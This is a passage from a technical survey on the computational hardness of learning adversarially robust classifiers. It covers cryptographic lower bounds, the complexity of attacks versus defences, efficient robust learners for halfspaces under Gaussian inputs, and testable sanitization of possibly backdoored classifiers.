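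A statistical query gives almost the same average for both classes unless its function happens to pick out the secret directions. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular, and each query can test only a tiny fraction of them. An SQ algorithm therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are far more precise than any realistic amount of data would allow.

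The task so far is just as hard without an adversary. To make labels easy to predict when there is no adversary, Bubeck and colleagues add a small coordinate that reveals the label, like the one in Prach and Lampert's task. The coordinate is 0 for one class and ρ for the other, so an adversary that can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can remove the difference.

In the 2019 version, Bubeck and colleagues state that the robust classifier tolerates changes of Euclidean length (log d)^0.49, while the inputs have length about √d. For a million coordinates, these lengths are about 4 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The tolerated change is small compared with the input, but it can be many times larger than ρ.

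The proof does not cover nearest neighbours. Bubeck and colleagues believe this method would also need exponentially many examples, because the distances from a new input to the two classes have very similar distributions. They also noted that few problems with such strong statistical-query lower bounds were known to have efficient solutions, and that all of these involved linear equations like those for parity.

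### A task with a secret key

Degwekar and colleagues constructed a task for which no efficient learner, inside or outside the SQ model, can find a robust classifier if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The task combines a pseudorandom function with an error-correcting code. The pseudorandom function F uses a secret key k to turn a string x into a single bit. F_k(x) is fast to compute with the key, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from one whose outputs are coin tosses, even after seeing its output on many strings. The error-correcting code rewrites a message as a longer string of m bits, and a decoder can recover the message even if up to m/8 of these bits are wrong.

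To generate an input with label b, which is 0 or 1:

1. Draw a random string x.
2. Let c be F_k(x) if b is 0, and the opposite bit if b is 1.
3. Encode x and c together with the error-correcting code.
4. Put b in front of the result.

The input now contains its label twice. The first bit states it openly, and the relation between x and c contains it in a form that only the key reveals. What a classifier can do depends on what it knows and how much time it has:

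- Without an adversary, a classifier that reads the first bit is always right.
- With the key, a classifier can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and compare c with F_k(x). It is efficient and stays correct when an adversary flips up to m/8 bits.
- With unlimited time, a learner can try every key. By the calculation above, about 18,000 examples are enough for a 1% robust error with a 256-bit key, but there are about 10⁷⁷ keys to try.
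- With limited time and no key, a learner can do no better than guessing once the adversary has erased the first bit.

The adversary in the last case sets the first bit of every input to 0 and changes nothing else. Suppose an efficient learner produced a classifier that was right on 60% of these inputs. A codebreaker could use the learner to test whether an unknown function is F_k for some secret key k or a truly random function. The codebreaker would generate training examples with the unknown function in place of F_k, run the learner on them, and try the resulting classifier on 1,000 new inputs with the first bit set to 0.

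If the unknown function is F_k, the classifier gets about 600 right. If the function is random, its value at each new x is an independent coin toss, as in Prach and Lampert's task, so c gives no information about the label and the classifier gets about 500 right. Chance variation is only around 16, so the codebreaker can distinguish the two cases. By assumption no efficient algorithm can do this, so no such learner exists.

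The error-correcting code makes a robust classifier possible, because without it an adversary could flip c and make everything after the first bit look exactly like an input of the other class. With a coded string of 8,000 bits, the classifier with the key tolerates 1,000 flips, while the one that reads the first bit fails after one.

With a small change, Degwekar and colleagues get a task that has no efficient robust classifier. They replace F_k with a function that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. Such functions can be proved to exist without any cryptographic assumption. A slow classifier can still decode the input and compute the function, so a robust classifier exists but is too slow to use.

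### Assumptions and perturbation sizes

The construction with the pseudorandom function assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Degwekar and colleagues call this the minimal assumption in cryptography.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier construction that relies on a more specific assumption. One class consists of random strings, and the other of outputs of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which stretches a short seed into a long string by computing squares modulo N = p·q, where p and q are primes. Under the quadratic residuosity assumption, nobody can efficiently distinguish squares modulo N from certain other numbers without knowing p and q, so nobody can efficiently tell the two classes apart without them either. As in the other tasks, an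 extra coordinate reveals the label.

Bubeck and colleagues stated that a classifier given the factors is both efficient and robust to changes in a constant fraction of the bits. Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in this argument, because the factors help only if a crucial part of the string is intact. If the adversary may have flipped some bits, the only known method is to try every possible set of flips, and there are about 3 × 10²³ sets for 10 flips among 1,000 bits. The classifier is therefore known to be efficient only for a constant number of flips. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their 2019 paper and noted that an error-correcting code repairs it.

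Degwekar and colleagues constructed another task in which no bit simply states the label, to address the objection that real data have no such bit. Its inputs have 8n bits. Strings in the first class satisfy a system of linear equations, each of which requires an even number of ones among certain bits. The second class contains the same strings with every bit flipped. A learner can recover the system from unaltered examples by Gaussian elimination, then classify such examples perfectly and generate new ones from both classes.

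The adversary flips a few bits at random. A typical equation that the learner finds involves about half the bits, so after a few random flips it is about as likely to fail as to hold. But the designer has hidden n equations in the system that each involve only about √n/3 bits, and most of these equations still hold after a few flips.

For n = 10,000, the strings have 80,000 bits and each special equation involves 31 of them. Except with negligible probability, each bit appears in at most 31 special equations, so an adversary with 100 flips can affect at most 3,100 of the 10,000 equations. In the first class, all the special equations hold before the attack, and at least 6,900 still hold after it. In the second class, all of them fail before the attack because reversing an odd number of bits changes their parity, and at least 6,900 still fail after it. A classifier that is given the special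 equations can therefore tell the classes apart by counting how many hold.

A learner without them would have to distinguish slightly corrupted solutions of a random-looking linear system from random strings. The learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption states that no efficient algorithm can do this. At the low noise level in this task, the assumption is strong enough for building public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. A similar task uses whole numbers modulo q instead of bits and relies on the corresponding assumption, learning with errors (LWE).

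| Task | Why learners fail | Changes that an efficient robust classifier tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and colleagues, secret directions | proved for SQ algorithms, with no further assumption | Euclidean length of (log d)^0.49, for inputs of length about √d |
| Bubeck and colleagues, secret prime factors | quadratic residuosity | a constant number of flipped bits, or a constant fraction with an error-correcting code |
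| Degwekar and colleagues, secret key | one-way functions | m/8 flips in a coded string of m bits |
| Degwekar and colleagues, secret equations | LPN | about √n flips in a string of 8n bits |
| Degwekar and colleagues, numbers modulo q | LWE | up to q/(4m) in each of m coordinates |

Gourdeau and colleagues generalized the idea of adding the label to the input. They convert any computationally hard problem in ordinary learning into a related problem that is easy to learn accurately but hard to learn robustly. The result holds for both the original-label and true-label versions of robust error.

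Researchers know many hard learning problems that are suitable starting points for such tasks. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes proofs that, under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, no efficient algorithm learns Boolean formulas or finite automata (simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time). *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the same conclusion for regions bounded by many planes, under assumptions about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

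Weaker assumptions may be enough. Cryptographic proofs show that a randomly chosen rule is hard to learn, but a lower bound needs only one hard rule. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives lower bounds for ordinary learning from NP-hardness, a worst-case notion of difficulty, if learners are judged on the number of examples they use as well as their running time.

### From a hard task back to cryptography

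Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose an efficient algorithm can generate a family of tasks and their inputs, and each task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs whatever the adversary does within its limits. Suppose also that one fixed, efficient attack keeps the accuracy of every efficiently learned classifier at or below 60%. Then one-way functions exist, and therefore so do pseudorandom functions and encryption with a shared secret key.

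The proof compares the distribution of attacked inputs from one class with the distribution from the other. These two distributions must be very different, because the robust classifier can distinguish them. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart from samples alone, or it would give a learner with more than 60% accuracy. A standard theorem converts any such pair of distributions into a one-way function.

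Some tasks also come close to providing public-key encryption. In the task with secret equations, anybody can learn to generate new inputs of both classes. To send a secret bit, the sender generates an input of the corresponding class and applies the attack to it. The receiver reads the bit with the robust classifier, which nobody else can find. This works only if the receiver can create the task and its robust classifier together, which may not be feasible for a task that comes from nature.

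Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification gave rise to public-key cryptography, or even to one-way functions. They suggest the optimistic reading that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have an efficient algorithm for learning it, which researchers have yet to discover.

This argument relies on plausibility. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a hard image task that produced one would not be a contradiction. The converse also requires a single attack that works against all efficiently learned classifiers, while real attackers usually adapt to the model they are attacking. Degwekar and colleagues do not know whether tasks that are hard only against adaptive attacks also imply one-way functions. Robust learning could therefore be hard for images even if that hardness has no cryptographic use.

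### Whether photographs hide a key

The constructions prove that a computational barrier to robustness is possible. Bubeck and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of limited computation. They considered the most important open question for this thesis to be whether hardness can be proved for natural distributions. Such a proof is hard even to formulate, because researchers do not agree on a mathematical description of natural images.

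In every task in the table, the designer chose a secret and generated the data from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a cryptographic lower bound is only as strong as its assumption and the distribution that the scheme generates. Nobody has shown that photographs contain a hidden key or anything equivalent. The task with secret equations is hard even without a label bit, but it still needs the secret.

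Experiments also suggest that photographs differ from the cryptographic tasks. In those tasks, adversarial training would leave an efficient learner at chance level, and more training data would not help unless the amount were astronomically large. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks do far better under attack than the 10% that guessing achieves, and extra images improve them further. Efficient algorithms can therefore learn at least some robust features of photographs.

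These results are consistent with tasks in which some robust features are easy to learn and others are computationally hard. The hard features could then keep robust accuracy below that of people, though well above chance. Neither the constructions nor the converse shows whether photographs are like this, because both concern tasks on which efficient learners achieve almost no robustness.

### Attack and robust training in the worst case

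*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares the attacker's problem with the defender's without assuming anything about the data. It studies ReLU networks, a common type of neural network in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative.

Marro and Lombardi proved that the attacker's problem, deciding whether some allowed change to a given input alters the network's answer, is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if an efficient program can check a proposed solution, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. In the proof, a network computes a logical formula, and a successful attack means finding values that make the formula true.

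The defender asks whether there are parameters for which no allowed change to the input alters the network's output. This question puts a "for all" inside a "there exists", just as adversarial training puts a maximum inside a minimum. The problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, even when the network has to be robust on only one input. Researchers conjecture that such problems remain hard even for a program that can solve any NP problem instantly. If they are right, robust training is strictly harder than attack in the worst case.

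Marro and Lombardi see this as a reason why attackers have broken so many published defences. But the proof relies on specially built networks. Setting all of an ordinary network's weights to zero meets the defender's condition, because a constant output is perfectly robust. To rule this out, the proof uses networks whose parameters represent some of the variables in a logical formula, while the formula's structure fixes the rest of the network. The theorem therefore does not show how hard it is to train a typical network on typical data.

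Attack is NP-complete, but their own experiments show that fast methods can come close to the best possible result on small networks. They took networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and used an exact solver to find the smallest change that alters the prediction for each image. They then ran a pool of fast standard attacks on the same images. The changes these attacks found were on average only about 4% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 2% larger on CIFAR-10, excluding the 12% and 16% of cases, respectively, in which the solver did not find a proven minimum. The higher worst-case complexity of robust training may likewise be a poor guide to how hard it is in practice.

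The theorem applies to defences built in during training. Marro and Lombardi also describe Counter-Attack, a check that runs when the classifier is in use. It attacks each input and flags it if a change of up to ε alters the prediction. If an adversary has changed an image by at most ε to get a different prediction, the original image lies within ε of the altered one and is classified differently, so an exact check always flags the altered image.

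An adversary with a larger budget has to find an input that gets the wrong label and keeps that label under any further change of up to ε. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the check is only as hard as an ordinary attack, so the defender has the easier problem. However, the system must solve an attack problem for every input and pass flagged ones to a person or a slower model. If the underlying classifier is not robust, the system flags nearly every input.

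### Hardness as a defence

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier by making its adversarial examples too hard to find. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) achieved this with digital signatures in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. The holder of a private key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Forging a signature without the private key is computationally infeasible.

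The method starts with any classifier that has a small standard error and is vulnerable to attack. Each input x comes with a signature of x and the public key to verify it. The new classifier checks the signature and returns the original prediction for x if it is valid. Otherwise, it reports tampering.

The adversarial examples of the original classifier still exist. With unlimited time, an adversary can change x slightly and search all possible signatures for a valid one. The signature is short, so the total change remains small. An efficient adversary cannot forge the signature, so its altered input triggers the tampering report.

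The adversary might try to replace the public key with its own and sign the altered input. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would require more changes than the adversary is allowed to make. Against efficient adversaries, the robust error is then practically equal to the original classifier's standard error. The protection fails if the adversary can change enough bits to replace the key.

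In a second construction, the classifier always returns a label and never reports tampering. Each input contains many copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if the label is 0. The classifier returns 1 if it finds at least one valid copy. An adversary cannot turn a 1 into a 0, because damaging every copy would exceed its budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires inserting only one valid signature, but the adversary would have to forge it. An adversary with unlimited time can do this, so the robust error against it is one half, but efficient adversaries almost never succeed.

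Garg and colleagues also combined their method with the hard tasks of Bubeck and Degwekar. The resulting task has a classifier that withstands every efficient adversary, but no efficient learner can produce one that withstands an unlimited adversary. Conversely, they proved that if efficient adversaries do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on data that a program can efficiently generate, then some NP problems are hard on average. It is not known whether such a gap also implies that one-way functions exist.

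Garg and colleagues left open whether computational hardness can protect classifiers from adversarial attacks on natural tasks such as image recognition. Ordinary image networks have no such protection, since the fast gradient sign method often finds an adversarial example with a single gradient calculation.

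## Efficient algorithms for robust learning

In the tasks where no efficient learner can find a robust classifier, a designer has hidden a secret in the data. Without such a secret, efficient robust learning is possible for some classifiers with a simple geometric form. The best understood are halfspaces, or linear classifiers, which label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) covers a much broader family of shapes. When the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the adversary's reach is small, its algorithm takes about as long as the best algorithms for accuracy alone.

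### Halfspaces without noise

A halfspace with weights w outputs the sign of w·x. Cullina and colleagues showed that RERM needs no extra data for this class under the usual perturbation sets, but left the question of computing time open. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) answered it for the realizable setting, where some halfspace has no robust errors.

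The weights w make no robust errors on the training set if

y(w·z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x)

This is usually an infinite list of conditions, but each one is linear in w. The average of two solutions is therefore also a solution, so the solutions form a convex set. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm for finding a point in a convex set, then works as follows:

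1. Start with an ellipsoid large enough to contain solutions, and take its centre as the candidate w.
2. Search the perturbation set of each training example for a z that the candidate misclassifies.
3. If there is one, the condition y(w·z) > 0 excludes the half of the ellipsoid on the candidate's side. Enclose the other half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

The number of rounds is at most proportional to d²·b, where d is the number of coordinates and b is the number of bits needed to write down the numbers. Step 2 is an attack on the current model, so the method resembles adversarial training, except that the attack on a halfspace is exact. For example, if the adversary can change each coordinate by ε, the worst change is the same as in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues.

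For other perturbation sets, Montasser and colleagues proved that the learner only needs an efficient procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it belongs to U(x) or returns a plane that separates it from U(x). They also proved that computing the robust error of even a single halfspace requires an approximate version of this procedure. U(x) does not have to be convex, because a halfspace that labels two points correctly also labels every point between them correctly. The result can therefore apply to rotated or shifted images.

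This efficiency does not extend to all slightly richer classes. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan showed in 2019 that robust learning against changes to every coordinate becomes computationally hard, under a standard assumption, when a quadratic function replaces w·x. This holds even in the realizable setting, and even though ordinary learning of the same class is efficient.

### Random label noise

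Real training labels contain mistakes. In the simplest model, each label is flipped independently with probability η < 1/2. No halfspace then fits the training set, so the ellipsoid method fails.

Montasser and colleagues solved this case for adversaries that can move an input by up to γ, whether γ limits the Euclidean distance or the change in each coordinate. A halfspace resists such an adversary on an input exactly when the input lies on the correct side of the boundary and more than γ away from it. Robust learning therefore becomes a search for a halfspace with a large margin. With the weights suitably scaled, s = y(w·x) is the margin of an example, and the learner minimizes the average of

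φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/γ) if s ≤ γ

φ(s) = λ(1 − s/γ) if s > γ

with λ set close to the noise rate η.

Setting λ to zero gives the hinge loss, which many standard methods use. If noise flips 20% of the labels, an input that the halfspace classifies correctly has an average hinge loss of 0.6 at a distance of 2γ from the boundary and 1.2 at 5γ, because of the flipped labels. The hinge loss thus penalizes a halfspace for keeping inputs far from its boundary. At λ = 0.2, the average is 0.32 at both distances, compared with 0.8 for an input on the boundary and 1.88 for one that lies 2γ on the wrong side. The average loss falls until an input is γ from the boundary on the correct side and stays constant beyond that.

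The function is convex, so a form of gradient descent finds its minimum in polynomial time. The resulting halfspace has a robust error of at most η + ε on the noisy labels against an adversary that can perturb inputs by slightly less than γ. Even a perfect classifier disagrees with a fraction η of these labels.

### Agnostic noise

In the agnostic setting, the wrong labels can follow any pattern, and finding a halfspace whose robust error is within ε of the best is computationally intractable. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) relaxes this goal. With all inputs scaled to have length at most 1, the learner's halfspace only has to withstand changes of up to (1 − ν)γ. Its robust error at that radius may be up to 1 + δ times the lowest robust error at radius γ, plus ε.

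Their algorithm uses an older one, similar to the perceptron, that processes examples one at a time. If some halfspace classifies all the examples it receives with margin γ, this older algorithm makes at most M mistakes. The new algorithm tries to give it only such examples:

1. Run the older algorithm on a list of examples, which is empty at first, to get a halfspace.
2. Find all the training examples on which this halfspace makes a robust error.
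3. With probability one half, stop and return the halfspace. Otherwise, add a random one of these examples to the list and go back to step 1.

Even the best halfspace gets some of the examples found in step 2 wrong, and adding one of these would mislead the learner. But if the current halfspace makes more than 1 + δ times as many robust errors as the best one, the best halfspace is right on at least a fraction δ/2 of the examples found in that step. A single run therefore avoids all misleading examples with probability at least (δ/4)^(M+1). Repeating the run about (4/δ)^(M+1) times and keeping the best result is enough. At δ = 0.1, this is about 4 billion runs for M = 5 and 4 × 10¹⁷ for M = 10.

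M is proportional to 1/γ² if the adversary can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to γ. For fixed δ and ν, the running time is 2^O(1/γ²) times a polynomial in d and 1/ε. If the adversary can instead change every coordinate by up to γ, M grows by a factor of log d, and the running time becomes d^O(1/γ²). Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no proper learner can substantially improve on this running time when ν is a small constant. Their proof assumes that even approximate solutions to 3SAT, a standard logic problem, take exponential time. Proper learners therefore need more computation to be robust to changes in every coordinate than to Euclidean changes.

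These algorithms are efficient only if γ is a fixed fraction of the inputs' length. Gaussian inputs have length about √d, so γ is about r/√d for an adversary that moves them a fixed distance r, and the first bound grows exponentially with d. Faster algorithms for this case use the fact that the inputs are Gaussian.

### Accurate polynomials can be fragile

The work on Gaussian inputs measures robustness by the boundary volume Bdry_r(f), the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point to which f gives a different label. As in the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the robust error is at most the standard error plus the boundary volume. For a halfspace and standard Gaussian inputs, the boundary volume is at most 2r/√(2π), or about 0.8r, in any number of dimensions.

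The standard algorithm for learning halfspaces from Gaussian inputs with agnostic noise is polynomial regression. It fits a polynomial p of degree k to the labels, coded as 0 and 1, by minimizing the average of |p(x) − y|. The classifier outputs 1 wherever p(x) exceeds some threshold. A polynomial of degree k in d variables has on the order of dᵏ coefficients, so the running time is about dᵏ, which is polynomial in d for fixed k. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), learning halfspaces with agnostic noise is intractable without an assumption about the distribution.

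Polynomial regression works well when the target classifier is robust. In 2008, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio showed that the degree it needs depends on the surface area of the target's boundary, weighted by the Gaussian density. When r is very small, the boundary volume is proportional to this area. If this area is small, a low-degree polynomial can approximate the classifier well.

The learned polynomial can have a much larger boundary than a halfspace. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that outputs the sign of the product x₁·x₂·…·x_m, with m = 1/ε². Its prediction changes whenever one of these coordinates crosses zero. At ε = 0.1, the product has 100 factors, and an adversary that can move each input by 0.01 can change the prediction for 55% of inputs, compared with at most 0.8% for a halfspace. Regression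 may not return such a polynomial, but its accuracy guarantee does not rule it out.

### A repair for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm learns robust classifiers that are about as accurate as the best halfspace, in about the same time as ordinary polynomial regression. It works for Gaussian inputs and some other bell-shaped distributions. Its last step uses randomized smoothing. For each input, the algorithm adds random noise many times and checks how often the prediction changes. If the prediction changes nearly every time, the algorithm reverses the original one. This removes small regions labeled differently from their surroundings. Random inputs rarely fall into these regions, but an adversary can find them easily.

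The noise is ten times as large as the adversary's reach r, so two points within r of each other have almost the same noisy neighbourhood. Suppose fewer than 10% of the points in the neighbourhood of x have a different label from x. Then, for any z within r of x, at most about 15% of the points in z's neighbourhood have a different label from x. If z itself has the other label, at least about 85% of its neighbourhood has the same label as x, so smoothing reverses z's label. After smoothing, every point within r of x has the same label as x.

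Smoothing has this effect on most inputs without reducing accuracy only if the polynomial is already fairly stable under random noise and has few isolated points. Lange and Vasilyan therefore add both requirements to the regression as convex constraints, which keeps it efficient. The final classifier's standard error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is O(r + ε). The running time is d^Õ(1/ε²), where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

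The method does not extend to shapes with thin parts. Suppose the target outputs 1 only in a flat band of width r/100. Almost all of the neighbourhood of any point in the band lies outside the band, so smoothing erases the band and leaves a constant classifier. At r = 0.1, a band through the centre contains about 0.04% of the inputs, so a learner that erases it cannot come within 0.01% of the best classifier.

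### An extra coordinate for distance

Lange and colleagues removed the restriction to halfspaces. Their target class contains every classifier f that, for some number K, satisfies

Bdry_r(f) ≤ K·r for every r > 0

Halfspaces satisfy this with K = 0.8, and more complicated boundaries need a larger K.

A natural approach is to search for a polynomial P that fits the labels and varies little, on average, within distance r of an input. This resembles TRADES, which penalizes changes in the prediction. But maximizing a polynomial over a ball is NP-hard in the worst case, so a learner cannot efficiently check whether a candidate meets the requirement. Limiting the slope of P everywhere would be easy to check but would ruin accuracy, because P has to rise steeply from 0 to 1 at the boundary.

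Their solution is to add one coordinate, a, and learn a polynomial Q(x, a). Ideally, for positive a, Q(x, a) would be the classifier's highest value within distance a of x. For negative a, it would be the lowest value within distance |a|, and Q(x, 0) would be the prediction for x itself. Suppose a classifier on a line outputs 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and r = 0.1. At x = 0.05, the ideal Q is 1 for a = 0.1 and 0 for a = −0.1, so the boundary is within distance r of x. At x = 0.5, it is 1 for both. For the ideal Q, the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) over all inputs equals the boundary volume.

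The training data contain only labels and no distances to the boundary. Lange and colleagues make up for this with a condition on the slopes of Q:

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

In words, Q must rise at least as fast in the direction of a as in any direction in the original space. To see why this helps, take a point z within distance r of x and move in a straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0). Along the way, a falls by r while x moves by at most r. By the slope condition, the decrease from lowering a is at least as large as any increase from moving x, so Q cannot rise. Moving from (x, −r) to (z, 0) gives the opposite inequality. Together,

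Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every z within distance r of x

Two evaluations of Q thus give a certified range for the prediction on the whole ball, so the learner never has to search the ball for an attack. Q may still be steep at the boundary. On a line, for example, any function g(x + a) with g increasing satisfies the condition, however sharply g rises.

The learner then solves an optimization problem:

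minimize the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|

subject to: the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is at most a constant times K·r, and the slope condition holds

The problem is convex in the coefficients of Q, so it can be solved efficiently for a given degree. Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing this method of adding a coordinate.

### Smoothing and thresholds

The exact slope condition may be too strict, because Lange and colleagues could not show that an accurate low-degree polynomial satisfies it everywhere. They therefore allow violations that are tiny on average, then smooth Q by averaging it over Gaussian noise of size σ, which is proportional to ε/K. The noise distributions around nearby points largely overlap, so if the average violation around x is small enough, the violation is small throughout the ball around x. Once widened by r at each end, the certified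 ranges hold for all but at most a K·r/4 fraction of inputs.

For this argument to work, the average violation must be exponentially small in r²/σ². A larger reach r therefore requires a polynomial of higher degree. Up to logarithmic factors, the degree is

K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴

The last step draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and turns the smoothed polynomial P into a classifier that outputs 1 where P(x, 0) is at least t. If P(x, 0) is 0.9 and the correct label is 1, the classifier is wrong with probability 0.1, which is the distance between P(x, 0) and the label. If the certified range around x is 0.85 to 0.95, the prediction can change within the ball only when t falls in that range, which also has probability 0.1. On average over t, a good fit therefore gives a low standard error, and narrow ranges give a small boundary volume.

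A threshold that makes few errors might leave many inputs near the boundary, or the reverse. To keep both numbers low, Lange and colleagues combine three thresholds. They cut the space into at most 25 parallel slabs and use one of the thresholds in each, choosing the cuts so that each threshold gets the right share of the errors and of the inputs near the boundary.

The final classifier has a standard error of at most opt_K + O(ε), where opt_K is the lowest standard error of any classifier in the target class. Its boundary volume is at most a constant times K·r. This constant can be large. The 24 cuts alone can contribute up to about 19r, which is 19% of all inputs at r = 0.01, while a halfspace's boundary volume at that distance is at most 0.8%. The theorem mainly describes how the boundary volume grows with K and r.

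### Running time with and without robustness

The running time is d raised to the degree of the polynomial, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. At K = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the degree is 101 for r = 0.01, 200 for r = 0.1, and 10,100 for r = 1. The theorem covers r up to 1/K, beyond which its bound on the boundary volume is trivial. In the worst case over r, the running time is d^Õ(K²/ε⁴).

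Lange and colleagues compare this with a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which see only averages over the data. Learning the same class with agnostic noise, without any requirement of robustness, has a cost of at least

d^Ω(K²/ε²)

where the cost is the number of queries divided by the square of their tolerance. If K·r is at most on the order of ε, the robust learner matches this exponent up to logarithmic factors, so robustness adds almost nothing to the computing time. For a larger reach, its exponent can exceed the lower bound by a factor of up to about 1/ε², and it is not known whether a better algorithm could close this gap.

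The comparison is favourable partly because ordinary learning with agnostic noise already takes so much computation. It does not imply that robustness requires no extra computation when accurate classifiers are easy to learn, as they are in Bubeck and colleagues' tasks, where an extra coordinate reveals the label. The theorem does not apply to those tasks because their inputs are not Gaussian.

The guarantee can also be stated as a bound on robust error. With ε = K·r, the algorithm runs in time d^Õ(1/r²) and has robust error at most opt_K + O(K·r).

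### An example with many halfspaces

Lange and colleagues analyse intersections of m halfspaces, among other classes. Such a classifier outputs 1 only if an input satisfies all m linear conditions, so the region labelled 1 has up to m flat faces. Each face adds at most 0.8r to the boundary volume, which gives K = 0.8m. For 1,000 halfspaces, K would be 800, and the exponent would be very large.

The true value is much smaller. Let M(x) be the largest amount by which x exceeds any of the m limits, which is negative if x satisfies them all. An input can be within r of the boundary only if M(x) lies between −r and r. M is the maximum of m Gaussian variables, so by a known inequality it falls in any given interval of length 2r with probability at most on the order of r·√(log m). Therefore K is O(√(log m)).

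Suppose that 1,000 perpendicular halfspaces each exclude about 0.07% of the inputs, so that half of all inputs lie in all of them. For small r, the boundary volume is about 2.4r, only three times the maximum for one halfspace. With a million halfspaces arranged the same way, it is about 3.5r. The volume grows slowly because most faces lie far from the centre, where there are few inputs.

Substituting K² = O(log m) into the general bound gives a running time of

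d^Õ(log m/ε⁴)

or d^Õ(log m/ε²) if the adversary's reach is small. Going from a thousand halfspaces to a million doubles log m and so roughly doubles the exponent. The lower bound for ordinary learning of this class is

d^Ω(log m/log log m + 1/ε²)

for a certain range of m and ε. It adds the two terms that the upper bound multiplies, so the upper and lower bounds do not match for this class.

A proper learner for a class of robust classifiers returns a member of that class, so its output is robust. Lange and colleagues note that Tikhonov and Vasilyan developed such a learner for intersections of halfspaces in 2026. Its exponent for d is on the order of log(m+1)·log(1/ε)/ε² and does not grow with r. But its accuracy guarantee is relative to the best intersection of m halfspaces, while the new algorithm's guarantee is relative to the best classifier of any shape with the same K.

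### Limits of the algorithm

The exponent is too large for the algorithm to be practical. With 1,000 coordinates and a degree of 100, the running time is about 10³⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run. For some natural classes, K also grows with the dimension. For convex sets, K can be on the order of d^(1/4), so the exponent grows with √d and the running time is no longer polynomial in d.

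The theorem also requires Gaussian inputs. Lange and colleagues extend it to strongly log-concave distributions, which are similarly bell-shaped, but the extension relies on a polynomial approximation result that Bizeul and Klartag have so far only announced. The distribution of photographs is probably neither Gaussian nor strongly log-concave.

Lange and colleagues show that without some assumption of this kind, learning the same class can require exponentially many examples. They consider inputs drawn uniformly from the codewords of an error-correcting code. For strings of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, there are codes with more than 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords in which any two differ in at least 100 places and so are at least 20 apart in Euclidean distance. A classifier can give each codeword any label and extend that label to all points within a distance of 10, so its boundary volume is zero for every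 r below 10.

Every labelling of the codewords is therefore highly robust. If the labels come from coin tosses, a learner can only guess on codewords it has not seen, as in Prach and Lampert's task. A million examples cover a negligible fraction of the codewords, so the error is about 50% even without an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri's guarantee does not help here, because a class containing all these labellings has a VC dimension above 2⁵⁰⁰.

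### Repairing a finished classifier

An organization that obtains a classifier from somebody else faces a related problem. The supplier may have planted backdoors, which are hidden weaknesses that let an attacker change predictions with tiny alterations to the input. In *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026) use the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. Directly testing the size of a classifier's boundary is hard, so they propose repairing the classifier instead.

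The approach takes its name from testable learning. A testable learner works under an assumption about the data, such as that the inputs are Gaussian. As *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* explains, it must either return a good classifier or reject, and it may reject only if the assumption fails. In testable sanitization, the assumption is that a given classifier f has a small boundary volume, as its supplier claims. The algorithm receives samples of the data and can query f at any point. It must either return a similar classifier with a small boundary volume or reject f, and it may reject only if the supplier's claim is false.

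Lange and colleagues note that sanitization works for any data distribution but starts from an existing classifier f, while their own algorithm learns a classifier from labelled examples. The code example does not rule out sanitization, because the sanitization algorithm can query f for the label of any codeword.

If f has a small boundary volume at radius r, the repaired classifier has a small boundary volume only at a radius of about r/√d. For CIFAR-10 images, where d = 3,072, the radius shrinks by a factor of about 55. Zampetakis and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can avoid this reduction for general distributions. For Gaussian inputs, the algorithm of Lange and colleagues keeps the radius and increases the boundary volume by only a constant factor, but it requires the target to have a small boundary volume at every radius.

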